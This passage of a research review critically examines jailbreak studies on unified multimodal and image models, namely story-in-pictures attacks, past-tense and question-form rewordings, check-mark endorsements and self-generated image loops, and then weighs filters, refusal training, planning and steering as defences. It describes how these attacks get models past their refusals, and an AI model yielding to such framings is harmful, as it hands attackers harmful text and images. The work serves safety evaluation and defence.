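Adding pictures to the words raised the rate by about 10 points on AdvBench, with a margin of error of about 5, and made no difference on HarmBench. On both benchmarks, the words alone accounted for most or all of the increase over the direct question. These rates aren't adjusted for relevance, so the extra 10 points on AdvBench may include answers useless to an attacker.

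Pictures alone worked about as well as words alone, which suggests that Janus-Pro can take in the story from either. But it isn't clear how much the story itself contributes, because the direct question not only lacks a story but is also presented differently from the question in the other three conditions. On HarmBench, the multi-turn attack succeeded 91.25% of the time with the whole story, and still succeeded 88.25% or 89.25% of the time when one half was left out. Guo and colleagues conclude that a coherent story is the main risk factor. To show that, they would need to present the question in the same way with no story or with an unrelated one.

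Which model draws the pictures also matters little. Janus-Pro's rate on AdvBench was 85.00% with its own pictures, 83.65% with BAGEL's and 85.38% with pictures from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is not a unified model. BAGEL gave nearly the same share of unsafe answers with Stable Diffusion's pictures (92.50%) as with its own (92.31%). One possible exception is that on HarmBench, BAGEL identified the intended question 63.00% of the time from its own pictures but only 50.75% from Stable Diffusion's. Models might interpret their own pictures more easily, but the pattern was much weaker on AdvBench and absent in Janus-Pro.

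The attack also works on two vision-language models that can't generate images. Given pictures generated by Janus-Pro or BAGEL, Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe answers to about 89% of the questions and InternVL3.5-14B to about 84%. The first version of the study said the attack exposed risks "unique to" unified models. The current version acknowledges that the weakness "extends beyond UMMs" (unified multimodal models) and argues that the only difference with a unified model is that the attacker can carry out the whole attack in one model.

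This much narrower claim fits the evidence better. The convenience is slight, since anyone can get pictures from a separate image generator. NarrativeAttack mainly reveals a weakness in the model's understanding side, which removing image generation would not fix.

The result still matters in practice to a unified model's operator, who has to check the text answer as well as the generated images. Filtering the images hardly helped, as one would expect when they are harmless. The attack success rate against Janus-Pro on AdvBench was 94.41% with an image filter and 94.61% without one.

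Guo and colleagues tried the newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, through Google's public website. It refused a harmful question when asked directly but answered it within the story. This single example shows that the attack can work on a newer model, but not how often it does.

### Harmful requests framed as history

The second attack began with text models. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with up to 20 past-tense rewordings per request, the attack succeeded on 88%.

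Part of this increase comes from allowing repeated attempts. The rate was 57% after one attempt, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 1%. The 88% figure also depends on using GPT-4 as the judge. The rate was 65% with Llama-3 70B as the judge and 73% with a simple rule-based judge. The increase was large with all three judges, so there is little doubt that the rewording worked on GPT-4o.

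*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) applied the idea to images. Its attack, PAST2HARM, presents a harmful image request as a question about history. Mukhopadhyay tested 100 requests from the same source on three models: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro, and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). SDXL is a dedicated image generator, so its results aren't about unified models.

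The table shows the share of requests that succeeded within eight attempts, according to the study's appendix. The full attack reworded the request further in response to the model's output.

| | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense alone | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 31% | 40% | 71% | 88% |
| Nano Banana Pro | – | 30% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-Image-2 | – | 20% | 41% | 56% |

These numbers are uncertain because the study reports different ones elsewhere. The abstract gives 100% for SDXL, 83% for Nano Banana Pro and 67% for GPT-Image-2, but a summary figure gives 65.9% for SDXL. Mukhopadhyay doesn't explain the differences.

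The results by category are also odd. Ten of the 100 requests concern financial fraud, so with one verdict per request, each model's rate in that category should be a multiple of 10%. The published rates are 76%, 54% and 42%. They could be averages over several runs, but the study doesn't mention any. Averaging the category rates, weighted by category size, gives about 85% for SDXL, 65% for Nano Banana Pro and 52% for GPT-Image-2, each 3 to 5 points below the overall rate in the table. It seems safe to conclude that the attack sometimes worked on both commercial systems, but the exact rates are not reliable enough to compare with other studies. Even if they were correct, a sample of 100 would leave a margin of error of 9 or 10 points for those two systems.

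GPT-4o judged the pictures. On a sample of 200, it agreed with one person 91.5% of the time (kappa 0.83) and with another 90.0% of the time (kappa 0.80). However, the success rate on SDXL varied with the confidence threshold for GPT-4o's verdicts, from 93% with a lenient threshold to 76% with a strict one.

Mukhopadhyay also took prompts found using one model and tried them on the other two. Between 52.7% and 56.0% of them worked, depending on the pair. We can't tell how much of this success came from the historical framing without knowing how often the second model draws the same content when asked directly. The transfer rate for SDXL was about 53%, lower than the 71% it reached with the past tense alone, although the 71% was measured with up to eight attempts.

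### The missing controls

There is no baseline of direct requests for either commercial system, so it is unclear how much the attack added. GPT-Image-2 drew 56% of the requests under the full attack, which is an increase of 56 points if it would have drawn none of them when asked directly, but only 26 points if it would have drawn 30%.

SDXL does have a baseline, and its rate rose from 31% to 88% when requests used the past tense. Mukhopadhyay describes SDXL's main safeguard as a classifier that examines only the finished picture, so the past tense can help only by changing what SDXL draws. The rate may have risen simply because a question about historical events is easier to draw than the original requests, many of which were for text, such as an email or a set of instructions.

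The comparison with the future tense has the same problem. Past-tense requests did better than future-tense ones on all three models, and the gap was largest on SDXL, at 31 points. If the past tense worked mainly by avoiding refusals, we would expect the largest gap on the models that refuse requests, not on SDXL. So at least part of the effect probably comes from the pictures themselves, or from how the judge scores them.

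The judge sees the original harmful request next to the picture. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of information can raise the share of pictures a judge calls harmful. Here, it might lead the judge to count an ordinary historical illustration as a success. The two people who checked the judge labelled the same request-picture pairs, so their agreement with it can't rule this out.

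One of the successes listed in the study came from a question about what prehistoric people looked like, and another from a question about the history of slavery. A museum or school might ask for either picture. If the results are educational illustrations, there may be nothing wrong with a service producing them.

The study lacks an obvious control, a set of ordinary history requests. Suppose again that a service forbids pictures of dogs on sofas. To test the historical framing, a tester might ask how Victorian families let their dogs sit on the furniture and, as a control, how those families arranged their sitting rooms. The tester would then send both pictures to the judge with the same description of the forbidden content. If the judge often flagged the control pictures too, the measured success rate would be too high. If the service refused the control requests, it would be blocking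 harmless history.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion came closer to such a control when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while refusals of harmless but sensitive requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. Those harmless requests were not written as history questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every question about the past could have done well on this test.

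### Tense or question form

Rewording a command as a question about the past changes both the tense and the sentence type. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) separated these changes by testing 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms on 16 text models. Every model was less safe with at least one other form than with commands. The worst was the conditional, which raised the attack success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over ten tries.

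They suspected the training data was the cause. In three public collections used to train language models after pretraining, 59% to 87% of requests were commands, depending on the training stage. To test this, they trained two copies of the same language model, one with examples of refusing only commands and the other with examples of refusing requests in many forms. The table shows how often at least one of ten tries produced harmful text.

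| Form of the request | Refusals trained on commands | Refusals trained on varied forms |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 23% |
| Present-tense question | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 40% | 11% |
| Past-tense question | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 85% | 8% |

In the first copy, changing the command to a present-tense question raised the rate from 0% to 38%, and using the past tense added another 20 points. Comparing only commands with past-tense questions makes the whole 58-point increase look like an effect of tense.

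Varied training nearly closed the gap, but it made the model less safe against plain commands. Klerings and colleagues think this is because the second copy's training included fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of that training still taught it to obey them. They trained on only a tenth of the full data, so the trade-off may be milder in practice.

The researchers also tested harmless requests on similar topics. A small model, Gemma-2 2B, refused all 100 harmful commands and 25 of 100 harmless ones. When the requests were phrased as past-tense questions, it refused 83 of the harmful ones and 17 of the harmless ones. Phrasing requests as past-tense questions made refusals less common whether or not the request was harmful, so the model was reacting partly to grammar.

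These findings all concern text. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) looked for a similar effect in image generation in *Question, Then Affirm*. They asked for pictures of a sign with a message on it and varied only how the message was expressed. A harmless example would be one sign stating that cats are better than dogs, another asking whether they are, and a third asking the same question with a check mark beside it. The check mark turns the question into an endorsement of the claim.

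The researchers first took 100 random requests each from MPUP, which pairs scenes with harmful text, and HateCheck, which contains hateful statements. The table shows how often each service returned a picture.

| | MPUP: statement | MPUP: question and check mark | HateCheck: statement | HateCheck: question and check mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 78% | 91% | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 98% | 99% | 19% | 29% |
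| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 95% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 95% | 96% | 53% | 81% |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error for 100 requests, and only those for GPT-Image-2 on MPUP and Ideogram on HateCheck clearly exceed it. But all eight go in the same direction, which would be unlikely if the form had no effect.

Xu and colleagues then chose 300 other MPUP requests for which GPT-Image-2 had failed to return a picture of the statement. Sending the same statements again produced a picture for 49 requests (16.3%), so the service doesn't always respond the same way to identical requests. The question with a check mark produced a picture for 130 requests (43.3%).

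Unlike PAST2HARM, this study scores meaning separately from refusal. Of the 130 pictures, 124 endorsed the original claim, about the same share as for the statements (46 of 49). When the sign carried only the question, 118 requests produced pictures, but only four endorsed the claim. Services have good reason to be more lenient with questions that endorse nothing. They are at fault when the finished sign makes the same claim as the statement but is still allowed more often.

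The 27-point gap on the 300 requests is probably larger than a typical user would see. Xu and colleagues picked requests that had failed as statements, which tends to make any other wording look more successful. In the random samples, GPT-Image-2's gap was 13 points on MPUP and 5 on HateCheck. A local AI model judged which pictures endorsed the claim, and Xu and colleagues don't report comparing its judgments with people's, although reading a short sign should be fairly easy.

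One of the study's controls, which replaced the check mark with an unrelated picture, only partly supports the explanation. GPT-Image-2 returned images for 80% of the random MPUP requests, and only 6% of all requests led to an endorsement, which confirms that the check mark supplies the endorsement. But the rate for plain statements was already 78%, so the question form by itself may not have made refusals any rarer in this sample. With 100 requests, this result could also be noise.

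None of the services discloses whether the model or a filter blocked a request, so Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison in text on Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open model. Over 108 matched sets, it refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by an affirmation. In 13 sets, it refused only the statement, even though its answers to the affirmed question endorsed the claim. Replacing part of the model's internal state with the state produced by the plain statement restored the refusal in 12 of the 13. The model had apparently recognized the endorsement, but the question had made it less likely to refuse. It is unknown whether the same thing happens inside an image service, where a filter that reads prompts could produce the same pattern by itself.

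## Testing whether reading and drawing weaken each other

NarrativeAttack works about as well when another model draws the pictures, so its success is little evidence that the link between understanding and generation makes unified models vulnerable. In a March 2026 study, however, Wang and Huang argue that this coupling is itself a "structural source of vulnerability".

Their attack, RICE, runs in two directions. In one, the model draws an image and is then given that image with a question, and the harmful output is text. In the other, the model writes a description and then draws from it, and the harmful output is an image. They tested both directions on BAGEL and Janus-Pro.

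"Coupling" could just mean that one product both reads and draws. It could also mean that sharing a network, or training it on both jobs at once, makes a model easier to mislead with its own output than with similar output from elsewhere. Wang and Huang mean the second, since they trace the interaction to a shared representation space and joint optimization. A high attack success rate isn't enough to show this kind of coupling, because an attack can use both functions without depending on any special link between them.

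### Where the extra harmful answers come from

Wang and Huang tested the direction that ends in text with 1,688 harmful requests from five public collections, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The full attack rewords the request and adds an image the model drew. They also tested versions with only some of these parts. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on AdvBench (520 requests) and across all five collections, weighted by size.

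| What the model received | BAGEL, AdvBench | BAGEL, all five | Janus-Pro, AdvBench | Janus-Pro, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, no image | 47.88% | 48.6% | 35.77% | 37.7% |
| Original request, noise image | 55.77% | 55.5% | 53.46% | 54.1% |
| Original request, unrelated image | 27.88% | 36.6% | 54.81% | 55.3% |
| Original request, model's own picture of it | 37.88% | 46.1% | 66.35% | 60.3% |
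| Reworded request, no image | 77.12% | 62.9% | 81.35% | 62.8% |
| Full attack | 89.62% | 75.3% | 92.69% | 75.4% |

On AdvBench, the full attack raised BAGEL's rate by 41.7 points. Rewording alone accounts for 29.2 of them, and the remaining 12.5 come with the image:

$$89.62-47.88=\underbrace{(77.12-47.88)}_{29.24\ \text{(no image)}}+\underbrace{(89.62-77.12)}_{12.50\ \text{(with the image)}}$$

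So 70% of the rise on AdvBench comes from rewording, which is a text jailbreak. But AdvBench is an extreme case for BAGEL. Over all five collections, rewording added about 14 points and the image about 12. For Janus-Pro, rewording added about 25 points and the image about 13.

The image step raised the rate by 6 to 18 points on every collection for both models, so the effect is probably real. But the text used with the image differs from the text used without it, so the change in wording could account for some of the 12.5 points.

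The judge also decided only whether an answer was unsafe, not whether it addressed the original request, and NarrativeAttack showed that many unsafe answers can be unrelated to the request. The baseline rates are uncertain too. Guo and colleagues found that Janus-Pro gave unsafe answers to 12.88% of AdvBench's direct questions, compared with 35.77% here, but they used a newer version of the judge and perhaps different settings. The differences within the table are therefore more reliable than the rates.

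### What an image does by itself

The fourth row is the simplest test of the claim. The model draws what the request describes, then receives that picture with the same request. If a model's own pictures were dangerous in themselves, BAGEL should have become less safe. Its rate fell by 10 points on AdvBench, and the change over all five collections was within the margin of error.

Janus-Pro fits the claim better. An image it generated itself raised its AdvBench rate by 30.6 points. However, a noise image raised the rate by 17.7 points and an unrelated image by 19.0, so more than half of the increase occurred even when the image had nothing to do with the request. The rest may depend on what the generated image showed, in which case an ordinary photograph of the same thing might have worked as well.

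Wang and Huang write that even arbitrary images raise the success rate. Noise images raised it for both models on all five collections, but unrelated images lowered BAGEL's rate on four of them. We don't know whether BAGEL refused more often or just discussed the picture, which the judge would also have counted as safe.

Attaching an image can also raise or lower the attack success rate of vision-language models that only read images. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, added the same blank white image to every request in a set and changed nothing else. The attack success rate rose from 48% to 81% for Pixtral-12B, an open model. On a different set of harmful requests, it fell from 18% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The image's colour also affected Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose refusal rate on a set of harmless but sensitive requests was 22 percentage points higher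 when the blank image was black.

The effect of the image can also depend on the wording. Zhang and colleagues disguised the same 100 harmful requests in four ways and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B with and without the blank image. The image lowered the success rate for three of the disguises and raised it by 10 points for the fourth, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The same could be true of RICE's image step, with its particular wording working better when a picture is attached.

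*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) found that, in the vision-language models it examined, adding an image shifted the internal activations towards the region where the language model represents safe requests, so the model treated the input as less risky than it was. This shift could help explain the Janus-Pro results even if image generation played no part in them. It doesn't explain why unrelated images made BAGEL safer.

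### The missing control

Wang and Huang did not give BAGEL a picture that another model had drawn from the same description. Without that control, they can't separate the effect of coupling from the effect of a relevant picture.

As defined, the attack passes only a finished image and some text to the model's understanding side. BAGEL would receive the same input if Stable Diffusion had produced the same pixels. The image's source can therefore matter only if a model draws images that are unusually easy for it to read. This seems possible for BAGEL, but less likely for Janus-Pro, which uses separate encoders for reading and drawing.

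Two models can swap pictures to test this. Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of unsafe answers when model $i$ reads pictures drawn by model $j$, with $B$ for BAGEL and $J$ for Janus-Pro. The average advantage of a model's own pictures is then

$$C=\tfrac12\big[(a_{BB}-a_{BJ})+(a_{JJ}-a_{JB})\big].$$

If one model draws better, that raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount, so the effect cancels out. A model's general tendency to give unsafe answers cancels out within its own bracket.

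The four rates that Guo and colleagues published for the one-turn version of NarrativeAttack give $C=4.0$ points on AdvBench, just outside the margin of error, and 1.9 on HarmBench, well within it. Even the 4-point difference may not come from BAGEL recognising its own pictures, since Stable Diffusion's pictures worked equally well on BAGEL. RICE is a different attack and could show a larger advantage, but it is equally possible that its image step would work just as well with another model's pictures.

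### From the model's own description to its drawing

To test the other direction, Wang and Huang used 2,215 prompts about sexual content, 931 from I2P and the rest from the Borderline and Explicit categories of *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image generators. The table shows how the share of pictures each judge called unsafe changed when BAGEL drew from its own description instead of the original prompt.

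| Prompts | Q16 | NudeNet | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 18.47% → 23.95% | 12.78% → 42.32% | 66.70% → 71.97% |
| Borderline | 15.36% → 15.49% | 48.62% → 60.77% | 93.26% → 90.62% |
| Explicit | 23.75% → 22.65% | 77.04% → 82.85% | 95.25% → 93.67% |

On I2P, the rate more than tripled according to NudeNet but rose by only 5.3 points according to Qwen2.5-VL. On the Explicit prompts, Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell, but by less than the margin of error. Janus-Pro's results also vary with the judge and the prompt set. Its rate on I2P rose from 6.55% to 25.35% according to NudeNet, while on the Explicit prompts none of the three judges' rates changed by much more than 2 points.

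Q16's figures deserve the least weight. According to *InGuard* (2026), Q16 was trained on data about social and moral values. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found it unreliable on that paper's prompts, and here it flagged fewer than a quarter of the pictures BAGEL generated from the Explicit prompts.

The other two judges may disagree because the attack mainly adds nudity to scenes that already matched Qwen2.5-VL's harm labels. On the Explicit prompts, both judges already counted most pictures as unsafe, which left less room for an increase.

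Wang and Huang say the description keeps the intent of the original prompt. But I2P includes fairly mild prompts, and a more literal, detailed version of a mild prompt can describe a more explicit picture. If BAGEL draws that picture, it is a safety failure, but BAGEL has followed its instructions, and a user who typed the same description would presumably get a similar picture.

It is also unclear what safeguard the attack bypasses. Wang and Huang show one example in which the original prompt produced a harmless picture and the model's description produced a harmful one. They credit safety alignment for the harmless picture, but the model may have interpreted the prompt mildly. In Peng and colleagues' tests, neither BAGEL nor Janus-Pro refused a single text-to-image request.

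Wang and Huang ran no controls for this direction because they thought it had too few parts to need them, but one of their comparisons partly fills the gap. SneakyPrompt, an older attack for ordinary image generators, brought BAGEL's NudeNet rate on I2P to 38.23%. RICE's 42.32% is within the margin of error of that figure, so most or all of the increase can occur without BAGEL describing the picture to itself. When the model wrote a neutral plan before drawing, the rate fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Both RICE and the neutral plan pass text from the understanding side to the generation side, so the content of the text seems to matter more than where it came from.

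### An experiment that would settle the claim

An easy first step is to give Janus-Pro's pictures and the reworded questions to DeepSeek-VL-Base, which has the same backbone but can't draw. If DeepSeek-VL-Base's rate of unsafe answers rose as much as Janus-Pro's, the effect would not require drawing or joint training.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for ability in *UniG2U-Bench*. They compared unified models with their base vision-language models on 3,000 questions about images. They first measured how the unified models' direct answers differed from the base models', then how the answers changed further when the unified models drew something before answering. Unified models generally did worse than their base models, and drawing first usually made the answers worse still. A safety test should also measure these two changes separately, because a model that stopped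 refusing harmful requests after unification would look unsafe even if its own pictures had no effect on it.

A base model and a unified model still differ in their training data, so a conclusive test would have to train its own models. The tester would start from one language model with safety alignment and build two systems. One is a single network that learns both to read and to draw. The other is a pair of networks, one that learns only to read and one that learns only to draw, using the same data. All of them would get the same refusal training, and the pair would exchange pictures and descriptions exactly as the single network passes them to itself. With $S$ for the single network and $P$ for the pair, the effect of coupling would be

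$$D=(S_{\text{loop}}-S_{\text{direct}})-(P_{\text{loop}}-P_{\text{direct}}),$$

where each term is a rate of harmful output, "direct" means a request answered or drawn straight away, and "loop" means that the output of one function feeds the other. The wording has to be the same in both conditions. The tester would calculate $D$ separately for harmful text and harmful images.

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such training is feasible on a small scale. The researchers built on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and compared models trained to read, draw or do both. They also found that a single model that planned and carried out image edits did slightly better than a pair that divided the work, scoring 18.88 against 16.66 on one editing benchmark and 68.33 against 66.48 on another.

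Because of that advantage, a safety test would again need harmless controls of equal difficulty, to show how much of $D$ comes from ability. The result may also depend on the architecture, so a tester would need to try at least two. When Wu and colleagues sent everything through the same layers, joint training improved reading and harmed drawing. When they gave all image data its own branch, the opposite happened.

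If $D$ were clearly above zero with ability matched, and people confirmed a sample of the judges' verdicts, Wang and Huang would be right that coupling is a weakness of its own. If $D$ were close to zero while both systems became less safe in the loop, the same risk would apply to any chat product that passes pictures or prompts between separate models.

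## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

An operator can choose safeguards without knowing whether coupling is a separate weakness, because a safeguard only has to stop harmful output, whatever its cause. The choice depends more on who controls the running system. A company that hosts the model can train it and filter both requests and finished images, but a developer who releases the weights can rely only on training and other changes to the weights.

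Every safeguard lets some harmful requests through and stops some harmless ones. Adding a second safeguard usually reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. If two filters miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of harmful requests, wrongly block shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless ones, and make unrelated errors, then together they have

$$\text{missed}=m_1m_2,\qquad \text{wrongly blocked}=1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

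If two filters each miss 20% of harmful requests and wrongly block 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they would miss 4% and wrongly block about 4%. Real filters often fail on the same requests, so the pair would probably miss more than 4%.

### Filters that read the request

An input filter can catch a request spread over several images or turns only if it receives all the parts together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes two checks that run before an image is generated. First, a language model checks whether the request breaks OpenAI's policy. Then a second model, which processes both text and images, checks everything that goes into the image tool, including uploaded images together with the prompt. This second check could catch a banned logo assembled from two harmless shapes, because it receives both shapes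 and the instruction.

OpenAI doesn't say whether either check also reads earlier turns, which a filter needs to interpret instructions like "Move it to the middle". Even a filter that reads them has to predict what the model will draw, so it can miss a mild prompt that the model illustrates too explicitly.

DALL·E 2, an older OpenAI image generator, gives a rough idea of what strict input filtering can achieve. Leng and colleagues tested it with their 30 template prompts, and their second classifier gave it an average unsafe score of 0.043, compared with 0.490 for FLUX.1-schnell. They attribute the low score largely to filters that rejected many requests before the model generated an image. They don't report how many requests the filters rejected or whether they would also reject harmless prompts.

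A filter that reads more of a conversation can also block more harmless requests. Under the made-up rule against dogs on sofas, a user might ask for a picture of a dog in the first turn and a sofa advert in the tenth. A filter that only looks for the words "dog" and "sofa" would block the advert. The operator should therefore include long, harmless conversations when measuring how often the filter blocks requests it should allow.

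### Training the model to refuse image requests

Training a model to refuse image requests requires examples that ask for images, because refusals learned from text requests may not carry over. It also requires a program that lets the model write before drawing. After a small amount of this training, Janus-Pro refused most plain requests for one subject but often failed to refuse when a request used an unfamiliar name for it. Training on more names and sentence forms should help, but anyone running an open model can still bypass the refusals by starting it in image mode.

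Aerni and colleagues measured the 89% refusal rate for plain requests using the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's request) that they had used in training. An operator with a different system prompt might see a different rate and should measure it again.

Little is known about how often this training makes models refuse harmless requests. The trained models refused none of the ordinary prompts from GenEval, but those prompts weren't chosen to resemble the forbidden subject. Requests for pictures of shoes, socks or hands would have been a harder test. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's text experiment, the training that blocked harmful requests written in the past tense also raised the refusal rate for harmless but sensitive requests to 22%.

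### Planning in words before drawing

A model that writes a plan before it draws can refuse at that point or leave the harmful part out of the plan. Wang and Huang tested this on the sexual-content prompts they used for RICE. They had each model plan the picture with BAGEL's official planning template and then draw from the plan. The table shows the share of pictures each judge rated unsafe, without and with planning.

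| Prompts and model | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, Janus-Pro | 97.36% → 81.00% | 70.71% → 47.76% |
| Explicit, BAGEL | 95.25% → 88.65% | 77.04% → 78.89% |
| I2P, Janus-Pro | 70.89% → 64.23% | 6.55% → 5.37% |
| I2P, BAGEL | 66.70% → 67.35% | 12.78% → 13.00% |

Planning clearly reduced Janus-Pro's rate on the Explicit prompts. BAGEL's rate on these prompts fell by 6.6 points when scored by one judge and rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error, when scored by the other. On I2P, BAGEL's rate rose slightly with all three judges (from 18.47% to 20.19% with Q16). Planning therefore reduced the rate consistently only for Janus-Pro, although Wang and Huang don't limit their claim of a consistent reduction to that model.

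Many of the plans were more neutral than the original prompts, which probably explains part of the fall. But Janus-Pro used a template designed for another model, and it may have drawn worse pictures from long plans. Running harmless prompts through the same planning step would show whether the pictures got worse.

Planning is too weak to use as the only safeguard. When planning was used, Qwen2.5-VL still classified 81% and 89% of the pictures from the Explicit prompts as unsafe. The plan can also be manipulated, since RICE uses the same writing step to make pictures more explicit.

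Wang and Huang didn't measure how much planning degrades responses to harmless requests. Counting refusals might miss the degradation, because a medical illustrator who asks for an anatomical drawing could get a clothed figure, which would count as a success.

Some services let users set how much a model plans a scene before drawing it. Developers can do this with OpenAI's newest image model, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). An operator who relies on planning for safety should test the model at the lowest setting users can choose.

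### Changing the model's internal representations

Other methods alter the vectors a model computes while producing its answer. The recent evidence for two of them comes entirely from text answers.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, start from a "refusal direction". They average a language model's internal vectors over harmful text requests it refused, do the same for harmless requests it accepted, and subtract the second average from the first. If $\hat d$ is the result scaled to length 1 and $h$ is the vector for a new input, basic steering replaces $h$ with

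$$\bar h=h+\alpha\,\langle h,\hat d\rangle\,\hat d .$$

The product $\langle h,\hat d\rangle$ measures how far the input already leans towards refusal. With $\alpha=1$, steering doubles that lean.

The vectors for images pointed partly towards refusal, whether or not the images were harmful. When D'Incà and colleagues steered one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused to describe 96.4% of safe images. They corrected for this by subtracting the average vector for randomly coloured images, which carry no meaning, and by steering only the inputs whose vectors still pointed towards refusal. The corrected method, MARS, needs no further training or collection of harmful images. They report that it produced a 59.4% gain in refusals for Qwen3-VL on video jailbreaks while preserving the model's ability on ordinary tasks.

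In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrain the model instead. They gave four open vision-language models 972 harmful requests, first as text alone and then with an image. Adding the image lowered the average refusal rate by about 32 points. The models still had an internal boundary beyond which they refused, but most of the harmful requests with images fell short of it. Training moved those requests back across the boundary while holding harmless ones in place. The average refusal rate on harmful inputs with images rose to 99%, and general ability fell by less than 2%.

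When Zhang, Li and colleagues pushed harmless inputs across the boundary, the models refused those too. This is good evidence that crossing the boundary causes refusals, but it also shows how a badly calibrated boundary would make models refuse harmless requests. A general ability test can miss these needless refusals if few of its questions resemble harmful requests.

The two studies also found that images shifted models in opposite directions, towards refusal in one study and away from it in the other. Both findings may be right, since the models and requests differed, but an operator can't assume that a correction tuned on one model will work on another.

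Neither group tested generated images. MARS steers the first token of a written answer, and a unified model that starts in image mode has no written answer to steer. Both methods might work on a model that generates text before an image, but that would need testing.

In concept erasure, developers fine-tune the generator so that a request for a forbidden subject produces something else. This needs no refusal step, so it can still work when a program sends the model straight into image mode. *EAR* (2025) presents an erasure method for unified models that generate images token by token, and describes itself as the first systematic study of erasure in such models. *Obliviate* (2026) addresses the same problem.

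Erasure suits a subject that a service wants to ban completely. It is a poor fit for harmful combinations of allowed subjects, because a service that allows both dogs and sofas can't erase either. Uploaded photographs may also supply the erased subject. A tester should ask for the subject under several names, then for related harmless subjects, such as a wolf or a dog on a rug. If the model draws those badly too, the erasure has made it less useful to legitimate users, even though the refusal rate is zero.

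### Filters on the finished image

A filter that checks the finished image works however the user phrased the request, but it misses harmful text answers. It also misses images that are harmful only in light of what the user wanted, unless it checks the request too.

Leng and colleagues repeated their comparison using an open filter, NSFW-detector. They counted blocked images as safe and sent the rest to OpenAI's Moderation API. Each row of the table covers 300 images. BAGEL's images were generated from the short template prompts, and the other models' images from the long versions.

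| Model | Unsafe images without the filter | Unsafe images with the filter | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 142 | 80 | 44% |
| SD3.5 Large | 84 | 57 | 32% |
| Janus-Pro | 184 | 133 | 28% |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 60 | 45 | 25% |
| TokenFlow | 90 | 90 | 0% |

The filter stopped fewer than half of the unsafe images from each of these models. TokenFlow's result suggests this may be partly because the filter mainly looks for nudity. Leng and colleagues note that TokenFlow can't draw sexually explicit pictures, so its unsafe images were probably violent, hateful or otherwise disturbing, and such a filter would miss them. This also makes the comparison between models less useful, because the filter helps most with models whose unsafe images are the kind it detects.

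Leng and colleagues conclude that, with the filter on, unified models were still consistently less safe than diffusion models. Their results include one exception. On the template prompts, the unified model BAGEL scored 0.267, which is slightly safer than the diffusion model SD3.5 Large at 0.277.

The choice of filter matters a great deal. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched the human labels on only 59.0% of the 400 labelled images, compared with 89.2% for the Moderation API. An operator who keeps a model's default filter may get very little protection.

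Filters also have to match the operator's rules. One service may allow battle scenes that a children's service forbids. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduces a filter meant to adapt to different policies, along with SafeEditBench, a set of edited images for testing whether filters generalize across policies. The researchers had planned to edit images from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe, but their editing tool, Nano Banana, wouldn't produce the explicit harmful images.

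An animation can be harmful even when each frame is harmless on its own, and a filter that checks frames one at a time would miss the violation. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports that OpenAI added special controls for animations made with its Images 2.6 model because the violation may lie in the movement or the order of the frames. OpenAI made some of these controls stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that such violations remain hard to detect.

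A unified model could also inspect its own image before showing it. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to train a model to find and fix flaws in images it has generated. The method is meant to improve image quality rather than safety, and a model that overlooks a harm when generating an image may overlook it again when checking the image.

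The share of blocked pictures that are harmless depends heavily on how rare harmful pictures are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pictures is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless pictures. Out of 100,000 pictures, it would block 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of its blocks would be mistakes. OpenAI says its users make 4 billion pictures a week, according to Mediasat. At that volume, the same filter would block about 40 million harmless pictures a week.

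### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI tested both versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts written to produce forbidden images. The table shows the results with all safeguards on.

| System and prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0, all | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare, all | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst, all | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
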